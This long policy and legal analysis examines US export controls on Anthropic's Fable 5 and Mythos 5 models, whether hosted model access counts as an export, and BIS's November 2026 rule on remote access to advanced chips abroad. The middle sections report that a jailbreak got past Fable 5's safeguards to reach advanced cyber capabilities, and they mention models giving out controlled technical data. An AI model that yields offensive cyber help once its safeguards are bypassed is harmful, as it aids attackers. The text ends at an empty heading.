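Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a budget hearing of the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global reported on 17 July. BIS does not need other departments' formal approval to impose a license requirement through an is-informed letter, but the State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses and have a say in whether an exporter gets one.

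Representative Pramila Jayapal asked whether Jassy had prompted the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and added that CAISI, not BIS, does this kind of assessment. It is unclear how much of this assessment the government had completed by 12 June. An official told Axios that the government ran its own tests after it became clear that the problem needed attention, and Anthropic says that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern.

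Two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two House Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, had already asked about this on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026). They sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. They asked which tests the department had relied on, who had run them, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted, who would decide, and whether other developers should expect similar letters.

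The four members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency process and given the public notice that ECRA requires when the government identifies an emerging technology to control. Kessler's later answer explains is-informed letters in general, but it does not settle whether Lutnick could use the emerging-technology power without those steps.

At the hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward if its testing system was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer suggests that developers who skip the voluntary review risk an order like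 the one Anthropic received. CEPA (2026) concluded that the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight, although the executive order had not changed.

### The security case and Anthropic's reply

In his letter, Lutnick gave the official reason for the order, which was his fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. A jailbreak made this more serious because Fable 5 was open to the public, so a foreign intelligence officer who got past the safeguards would not have needed to steal anything or join Project Glasswing. Officials told Fox Business that the jailbreak gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. They also accused the company of "recklessness" in its response and said it could have avoided the order by engaging more seriously.

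Concern about Chinese access may also have motivated the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since Amazon's report was about Fable 5. But the claim rests on one unnamed source, and Anthropic says officials did not mention Chinese access when they discussed the controls, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*.

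Anthropic's main reply was that the order singled out Fable 5 for something other models could also do. It tested this claim by giving other models the tasks in Amazon's report. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw. If this is correct, Amazon's technique gave foreign intelligence services nothing they could not already get from other models. Anthropic also warned that no developer knows how to prevent every narrow jailbreak, so recalling models over them would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

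These results are good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about how far someone could have taken the technique. Even if it produced only harmless answers, it still got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic says that the technique did not expose any abilities unique to Mythos, which directly contradicts the officials who spoke to Fox Business. Anthropic has described its tests publicly, while the officials spoke mostly anonymously and gave less detail. Still, Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and ran the comparison itself.

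In an open letter on 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions. They wrote that other leading models had the same problem. Critics also argued that the order mostly hurt defenders. Newstex quotes one who described the supposedly dangerous behavior as work that defenders do every day. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 specifically to organizations that protect software, and the order took it away from them while attackers could still use other models. The second letter partly addressed this objection by giving access first to organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

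### Allies, customers and the cost

The order applied equally to allies and to China. A hospital in Toronto or a bank in Frankfurt lost access on the same evening, though nobody had suggested that either was a risk. Before the G7 summit in June, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney cited the episode as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", HEAL Security reports.

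The order also conflicted with the administration's own trade policy, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out. In July 2025, Trump had created a program to sell allies complete packages of American AI, including infrastructure, tools and models, and to speed up their export licenses. A foreign government that bought such a package now had reason to think Washington could switch off the model in it with a letter. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) summarized the message to allies as "Don't build your future on U.S. AI". The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that foreign customers might gradually leave and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model.

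Customers in the United States had practical problems too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised companies to find every product and automated process that could call an advanced model, directly or through another supplier, and to check whether foreign employees or contractors had access. The firm also suggested that companies reroute requests to other models and record when access stopped and what they used instead. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

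There seem to be no public figures for the revenue or customers that Anthropic lost. Anthropic said in its June statement that the order affected a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is the model's reach, not the number of people who left. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, the company mentions the shutdown and warns that similar actions could happen again and seriously damage its reputation. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a passage from the prospectus about "material revenue losses", but that passage is about the government's actions in February, when Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

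The available estimates are forecasts. After the controls ended, FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value in 90 days from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Quarterly revenue is also a poor measure of the shutdown's effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi attributes slower growth in the third quarter to stronger competition, unpopular models and Fable's data retention policy, among other things. The shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter. It began when Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so Anthropic had few established sales of the model to lose.

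## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Lutnick withdrew the June controls before any court had ruled on them, so it is still unclear whether the Commerce Department can require a license for the use of a hosted model. The sentence Bloomberg quotes from his first letter requires a license for exports, reexports and transfers of the two models but does not mention hosted access, so on its own it could be read as covering only copies of the weights. But in the second letter, which Axios quotes, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to "export" Mythos 5 to approved organizations, which were customers of a hosted model. That permission makes sense only if the department regarded their use of the model as an export.

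The department is right only if the model is an item under the EAR and answering a prompt sends that item abroad or releases it to a foreign person.

### Is the model an item?

The weights are almost certainly subject to the EAR, because they are an unpublished file on an American server and the EAR cover software and technology in the United States. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for export control law. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees.

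Lutnick's letter named "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model", not their weights. According to Mayer Brown's article on Mondaq, this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology. Lutnick seems to have meant the whole running product, because the letter lists Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately even though they share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. The EAR have no category for a product's abilities, so BIS has to identify the controlled item among the weights, other software and chips that make up a running model.

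It also matters whether BIS treats the weights as technology or as software. To count as technology, they must be necessary for developing, producing or using something else. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries that shaped much of the US control list, includes "models" and formulae among the forms technical data can take. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* concludes that a trained model could conceivably qualify. But it adds that controls on technology are tied to a specific listed item and apply only if the item needs that technology to reach its controlled performance. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item for which the Anthropic models were necessary.

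If BIS treated the weights as software, it would avoid that problem but create another. Weights resemble object code because only a machine can use them, and giving a foreign person object code inside the United States is not a deemed export. Either way, BIS has jurisdiction over the weights. It is harder to say whether a user who types a prompt receives them in any sense.

### Does an answer release the model?

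BIS first considered a similar question after a company asked in October 2008 about cloud and grid computing, in which customers run programs on someone else's machines. BIS replied in January 2009 that providing computing capacity is a service and is not subject to the EAR unless the provider also exports controlled software or technology. If a customer uses the machines to send controlled data abroad, the customer is the exporter. In January 2011, BIS reasoned that because the provider is not the exporter of its customers' data, it does not make a deemed export when one of its foreign network administrators sees that data.

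The November 2014 opinion is the closest to the case of a hosted model. A company asked BIS about online stores whose customers use all of a program's features on the server without downloading it, and BIS did not consider this an export of the program. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign user running Adobe Photoshop on an American server, who can do everything that a buyer of the program can do. DeButts (2014), a lawyer who summarized the three opinions, wrote that they showed how companies could legally provide cloud software to foreign customers without export authorization.

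BIS narrowed the meaning of "release" in a 2016 rule. A Harvard Law Review essay quotes the agency's explanation that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, so the essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an answer as a release of the model.

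The government would need different arguments for a user in Toronto and a Canadian user in San Francisco. For the user in Toronto, it would have to show that Anthropic was "sending or taking" the model out of the country, which is the EAR's basic definition of an export and, according to HEAL Security, the one the letter cited. But only the model's answer crosses the border. For the user in San Francisco, the government would have to rely on the deemed export rule and show that the answer revealed technology or source code belonging to the model. An answer such as a poem or a corrected spreadsheet formula reveals almost nothing about the model's weights.

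These precedents favor Anthropic but don't settle the matter. Each opinion answered one company's question, and Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) criticized the first two for addressing only a few scenarios. Photoshop is also a poor comparison for a model that can explain how to build something. National Law Review's *Cloud-Based Export Compliance* notes that the 2009 opinion counted technical assistance, such as instructions and consulting, as technology that could bring a cloud service under the EAR. It also warns that some cloud services transmit software to the user's computer to make the service faster. An AI company whose app runs a small model on the customer's phone would therefore be exporting that model, even if its large model never leaves its servers.

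### The argument from distillation

The Harvard Law Review predicts that the government will argue that access to a hosted model is equivalent to release, because users can distill the model. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models, so it would struggle to deny that the risk is real.

The essay replies by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover something like the source code from object code, although this is slow and difficult. BIS still does not treat giving someone object code as a release of the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a prompt a deemed export. Distillation is arguably even further from a release, since it produces a different model with different weights.

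The government could answer that distillation works well enough in practice to undermine its controls. That would be a good reason to restrict bulk querying, but not to require a license for every foreign user. A bookkeeper who asks Fable 5 twenty questions a day can't train a competing model on the answers, but the June letter applied the same rule to her as to a laboratory collecting millions of answers.

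### When a single answer is controlled technology

The government has a better argument if it relies on Rozenshtein's theory that an answer can itself be controlled technology. He points out that the EAR cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks, so an answer needed to develop such software could qualify. Release would be easy to show, because the user receives the answer.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* goes further and says that existing law clearly covers some outputs, since the definition does not depend on whether a person or a machine produced the information. It describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading US developers. Working with an expert on the State Department's weapons regulations, the institute asked straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment, without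 trying to get around the safeguards. Every model produced information in at least one category that would likely count as controlled technical data. The tests show that the problem is more than theoretical, but they concerned the weapons rules, not the EAR, and the institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct.

Suppose a user in Shanghai asks how to make a component for a chipmaking machine on the control list, and the model works out materials, temperatures and tolerances that nobody has published. If the answer is correct and the component needs it to reach its controlled performance, it is plausibly controlled technology, and sending it to China could require a license. If the user instead asks how chipmaking machines work and the model summarizes a public textbook, the answer is published information and outside the EAR.

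Just Security considers the company that runs the model to be the exporter, because it decides who gets access and which safeguards to use. In the 2009 opinion, the customer was the exporter, but that customer supplied the controlled data, whereas a chatbot company's own model generates it. Civil liability for export violations does not require intent, so a company could be liable even if a user jailbroke the model to get the data.

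A company would find it very hard to check each answer. An expert may need hours to classify a piece of technical information, and the license requirement also depends on who receives it and where. The same answer might need no license for a Canadian in Canada but be a deemed export for a South African in the United States. An API provider usually knows neither the user's nationality nor whether the model's answer has appeared in print.

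Companies can manage the risk more easily among their own staff. Homeland Security News Wire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) warns that a safety test of an unreleased model, such as one that checks whether it can help make chemical weapons, could give the tester controlled information. Just Security recommends technology control plans, which universities and defense companies already use. Under such a plan, a laboratory would screen the people with access to its internal models and log what they do.

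Even if the outputs theory is correct, it does not easily justify the June letter. Lutnick did not single out dangerous answers or name the controlled items they would help someone make. The Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has yet requested involve only potential access, which BIS has said is not a release. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access would need a preventive justification, that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The two sides disagreed about this factual question. The outputs theory would better support an order to block certain kinds of answers, which is roughly what Anthropic's new classifier did.

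### Published information and free speech

The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have used the exclusion for published software, since Fable 5 was available to the public. This argument seems weak because the exclusion requires that people be free to share the software further. Anyone could use Fable 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could get a copy to share.

The exclusion applies more readily to individual answers, many of which repeat public information. But an answer does not count as published just because it came from a public chatbot. Just Security argues that a reply to one user is not published to everyone, and that a model can combine scattered facts into something no public source contains.

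A model's answers are also text, so restricting them may raise a free speech problem. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says the best argument for protecting them rests on listeners' rights. The Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment protects people who receive speech, and the legal scholar Eugene Volokh notes that this includes speech by foreign propagandists and the dead. A listener's right therefore may not depend on the speaker being a living American. The paper adds that having a reader does not automatically make a model's output speech, because intention still matters.

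This argument works best for Americans who lost access to Fable 5, because the Constitution clearly protects them as listeners. The government could reply that its order restricted only exports to foreign persons and that Anthropic decided to shut out everyone else. It could also cite the long history of controls on code. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* says the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code. It says the new step is using rules about separate transfers to regulate a service that people can call at any time.

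### The two powers in the June letter

Neither of the powers that Lutnick invoked settles whether remote access is an export. ECRA's section 4817(b)(1) allows Commerce to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of emerging technologies, including by informing an individual company that it needs a license. The provision for informing individual companies helps the government, because it means that Congress expected Commerce to impose some controls by letter. But the section covers the same kinds of transaction as the rest of the statute and does not add remote access.

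The power also requires the government to have identified the technology as emerging and essential to national security. The four House members asked, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, whether Commerce followed the process for making that identification. If Commerce had to complete that process first and did not, this part of the order's legal basis fails even if access is an export.

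Section 744.22 of the EAR, the provision on military intelligence users, applies only to a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for seeing a risk of diversion to such users. But it says that using that risk to require a license for every foreign person in every country is "without precedent".

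The government's best defense of the worldwide reach is that a hosted model is easy to divert. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a company in Singapore or disguise his location, so a ban limited to China might achieve little. But many products are easy to divert, and if that were enough to justify worldwide controls, BIS could use a rule about a few countries' spies to require licenses for exports generally. It is especially hard to see how the provision covers a Canadian engineer at Anthropic, whose identity the company knows.

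The Treasury Department's sanctions powers cover services more clearly than Commerce's export control powers do, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. The Harvard Law Review still considers Treasury's powers a worse basis for the June order. The emergency powers law behind them contains the Berman Amendment, which prevents the government from using that law to restrict "informational materials". A model's answers arguably count as such materials. ECRA, the law Commerce relied on, has no such exception.

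### The Legion lawsuit

A court had a chance to decide these questions in *Legion LegalTech v. United States*. Legion, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case management software for lawyers, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026. It had built its product on Fable 5, and some of its software developers were Canadians working from Canada, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The order therefore targeted some of an American company's own staff. Anthropic was not a party to the case.

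Legion claimed that the order exceeded ECRA and the emergency powers law and violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets standards for how federal agencies make decisions. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed a contractual right to use the model and sought a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the order during the case. According to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*, Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, said he sued because the government could do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

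Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion then voluntarily dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). The court never decided whether access to a hosted model is an export. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers says that every company building on American AI still faces the same threat.

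Legion might have lost even with good arguments about the meaning of "export". ECRA exempts BIS's actions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although Lawfare notes that companies can still argue that the agency exceeded its statutory authority. FedEx tried this in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce et al.* (2020), objecting to its liability for customers' illegal shipments. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022. To win such a case, a company has to show that the agency clearly exceeded its powers, not just that another reading of the law is better.

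### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered giving BIS explicit authority over remote access. Representative Michael Lawler's Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would add remote access to the activities that BIS can license and penalize under ECRA. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS could use the power only after a finding that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

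The bill's supporters are mostly concerned about Chinese companies renting advanced chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) calls renting chips through the cloud a loophole. But the House bill applies to remote access to controlled items in general, so it could also cover a hosted model if the model counts as a controlled item. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced the Senate version, S. 3519, in December 2025. It covers only cloud infrastructure services, according to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. A company that sells answers from its own model, rather than computing power, might fall outside it.

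Neither version had become law by late June 2026. The House bill was with the Senate Banking Committee. On 25 June, almost two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) urged the Senate to pass it. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation.

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both cite the bill as evidence that current law does not cover remote access, because Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) says only that ECRA does not "explicitly" address remote access. Courts are also reluctant to interpret a statute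 using a later bill that has not become law. BIS's consistent position since 2009 is better evidence against the June letter.

### What this means for a company that sells API access

Mayer Brown describes a broad and a narrow reading of the letter. On the broad reading, a company exports its model whenever it lets a foreign person use it. Serving most foreign customers still would not require a license, because BIS has abandoned its control on model weights. But the company would have to apply the EAR's rules on destinations, listed companies and military users to every API account and every foreign employee who uses the model at work, as if it were shipping the model to each of them.

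If BIS then sent the company a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, the company would also have to identify which of its users were foreign persons. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably for this reason.

On the narrow reading, BIS was concerned with the models' ability to produce cyberattacks and was not claiming authority over hosted models in general. A company that sells a translation tool could continue to treat API access as a service, but one whose model finds software vulnerabilities would have reason to expect a similar letter. That company should be able to restrict who uses the model and what it answers at short notice. On either reading, an individual answer from a model might still be controlled technology.

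The cloud opinions support the narrow reading, but the government has not adopted it. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for the "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models, according to Fox Business. He did not say that hosted access had never been an export. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a temporary category for items not yet on the control list, once it identifies which technical characteristics make a model dangerous. Developers could then check their models against the rule before release.

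## Controls on chips and on data centers abroad

The government's power over hosted access is in doubt, but hosted models run on chips, and BIS has licensed chip exports for years. Its chip rules therefore strongly affect where a developer can run a large model and whom it can serve from there. Since 19 November 2026, the rules have also depended on who uses a foreign data center remotely, even if the chips are never moved.

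### Which chips can go to China

BIS imposed its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022 to slow the modernization of China's military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on 17 October 2023, replaced one of the technical tests, the speed at which chips exchange data, with performance density, which is computing power relative to a chip's size. It also extended the license requirements to 43 countries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS added countries including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) because it had seen Chinese organizations using third countries to obtain restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. Since 17 November 2023, suppliers have also needed a license to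 supply companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever those companies operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H100 can do about 495 trillion of these per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 2 × 495 × 16, or 15,800. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half as long, so the TPP is the same.

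Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, for Chinese customers after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but it has fast memory, which matters a good deal when a trained model answers prompts. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia in a letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia warned investors of charges of up to $5.5 billion. In July, Nvidia said the government had assured the company that it would grant the licenses, though the license requirement stayed in place. The government changed the legal status of a named product without publishing a rule, as it did a year later with its letter to Anthropic.

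In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on exports of much stronger chips to China. It had reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. It now reviews them case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided the exporter meets certain conditions. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, qualify. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, which is over the limit.

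Several of the conditions BIS set out in the Federal Register protect American buyers. The exporter may not divert foundry capacity from chips for US customers, and its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If Nvidia shipped 400,000 H200s to US customers, it could ship at most 200,000 to China and Macau, and this limit would stop rising once US customers moved on to newer chips. The Chinese recipient also has to screen its users so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely, and its cloud customers have to promise not to transfer the weights of models they train on the chips. BIS imposed these conditions on remote use ten months before its November rule.

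### Renting chips outside China

The 2023 rule stopped a Chinese company from buying H100s for its own site in Malaysia, but it did not clearly stop a Malaysian company from buying the same chips and renting them to the Chinese company. BIS's cloud opinions treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export.

Chinese companies made use of this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that as demand in China fell, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, ranking far higher than their economies would suggest. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says that companies from China and other restricted countries have been able to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

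Import figures alone do not show how much of this was rental, smuggling or ordinary growth, since American cloud companies also build in the region. National Law Review suggests that some chips did go on to China, but notes that companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent legally. BIS has judged the risk of diversion in several of these countries unacceptable, but that judgment does not measure how many chips were smuggled.

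The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that the US government wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a special entity list. This account is second-hand and doesn't show where Megaspeed's chips went. The same article says that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those disclosures should eventually provide better evidence.

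In May 2025, BIS tried to discourage offshore rental without banning it. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement in which BIS told suppliers to be wary if a cloud provider trained AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS called this a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and warned foreign companies that they could be put on the Entity List for doing such training. But these warnings depended on a possible military use, so a Chinese company training a shopping assistant in Johor could reasonably think they did not apply to it.

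### The data-center rule of November 2026

BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once even though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the agency said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. WilmerHale take this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that a recent executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence".)

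The new section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data center in any foreign country if the sender knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain customers access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Aggregate TPP is the summed TPP of all the chips in a group. These customers are companies that are headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is. BIS reviews applications case by case and allows no license exceptions.

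Since an H100 has a TPP of 15,832, the number of H100s at the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

or 95 servers with eight chips each. National Law Review work out the equivalent for newer hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
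| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive each year without a license. At 40 percent of their peak speed, a reasonable assumption for training, 758 H100s would complete about 10^25 operations in a year. They could repeat the training of DBRX in a little over three months, but GPT-4 would take about two years and a model at the old 10^26 threshold more than ten. BIS says it wants to prevent companies of concern from training advanced models, yet the license requirement begins well below the computing power that a frontier developer uses. The low threshold makes more sense if one also considers running models, which BIS mentions too and which can be useful on a much smaller scale.

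For a company with several sites, BIS adds up the access that customers get across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads as one. A provider that offers 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Singapore as a single pool is over the threshold. *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) points out that BIS has not clearly said whether a provider must also add up separate customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s at one site, each has about 6.3 million TPP, but together they have 12.7 million. A cautious provider would apply for a license because the combined figure is over the threshold.

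The rule does not cover data centers in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering section 744.24, although other controls on military users and listed companies might still prevent it. American companies have no matching exemption abroad, so an American cloud provider needs a license to rent out the same 5,000 chips in Frankfurt.

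### What suppliers and data centers have to find out

A chip seller cannot avoid the license requirement by asking no questions. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS expects the seller to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls them. National Law Review quotes BIS as saying that the ownership check is meant to catch "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

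The license obligation continues after delivery because a change of use can count as an in-country transfer. If a data center in Norway buys chips for Norwegian customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a company from Shenzhen, the operator needs a license, even if somebody else imported the chips. An exporter that ships without a license has to warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

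Data centers that were already serving such companies before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue, and applying for one by then is not enough. The provision refers to a "significant volume" of computing power without defining it, though WilmerHale think BIS probably means the 12 million threshold. A data center that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", which puts its next order of chips at risk as well as its existing contract. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to check how much a data center depends on customers it may have to drop, because the data center may need their rent to repay its loans.

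BIS made one exception, for commercial recommender systems. A Chinese online store may rent any number of chips abroad to rank products or suggest videos, provided it uses that computing power for nothing else and the exporter files a report with BIS. The definition of a recommender system excludes systems that generate new content, so the store would lose the exception if it also used the chips to write product descriptions.

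### When a permitted customer serves a Chinese company

BIS's explanation of the phrase "to or for" is the most important passage for model developers. Holland & Knight quote BIS as saying that the license requirement also applies if a data center gives access to a customer from outside the D:5 countries that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them, or is "providing SI models to a D:5 company".

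Without the part about training, a Chinese laboratory could hire a contractor in Thailand to rent 5,000 chips, train a model to its specifications and send back the weights. The part about providing models goes much further, because selling ordinary API access could count as providing a model. A firm in Seoul that runs a customer-service model on rented chips in Japan, and has a Chinese airline among its clients, may fit the description. BIS is controlling the chips, so the model's origin makes no difference, and even a free open-weight model could be covered.

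The license requirement falls on whoever exports or transfers the chips, usually the supplier or the data center operator. A developer that only rents chips does not need to apply for a license, but the operator will want to know who the developer's customers are. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to amend their contracts with customers, who may then have to amend the terms they offer their own customers.

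It is unclear how to apply the threshold to a hosted model. Suppose the Korean firm uses 5,000 H100s, or 79 million TPP, and Chinese-owned companies account for 2 percent of its traffic. If BIS counts only the capacity these companies use, the figure is 1.6 million TPP and nobody needs a license. But any of the 5,000 chips might process a given prompt, so BIS could instead consider the companies to have access to all 79 million TPP, which is far over the threshold. The first reading seems more sensible, because BIS says it is concerned with significant volumes of computing power. A developer that relies on this reading should at least record how much of its traffic comes from Chinese-owned customers.

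### The five countries and the UAE

The second main part of the rule requires a license for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. It applies even if a local hospital wants the chips for its own research. BIS reviews license applications case by case, considering US security and foreign policy, how well the country enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with BIS. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system.

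The exception for companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, gives American cloud providers a considerable advantage. If Microsoft and a Malaysian competitor each order 10,000 B200s for Johor, only the competitor's supplier has to apply for a license. Microsoft's supplier has to send BIS a monthly report listing the product, its TPP, the quantity, the parties and their ultimate parents. The first reports were due on 1 December 2026. The exception applies only to the license requirement based on destination, so Microsoft would still need a license under section 744.24 if it supplied too much computing power to Chinese-owned customers.

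Holland & Knight reports that the UAE has separate terms, under which exporters need a license unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities. The firm describes the license requirement as new, but the UAE was already on the wider list of October 2023, so the exception for preapproved entities is probably the main change. BIS's summary of the rule mentions only the other five countries.

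### Three examples

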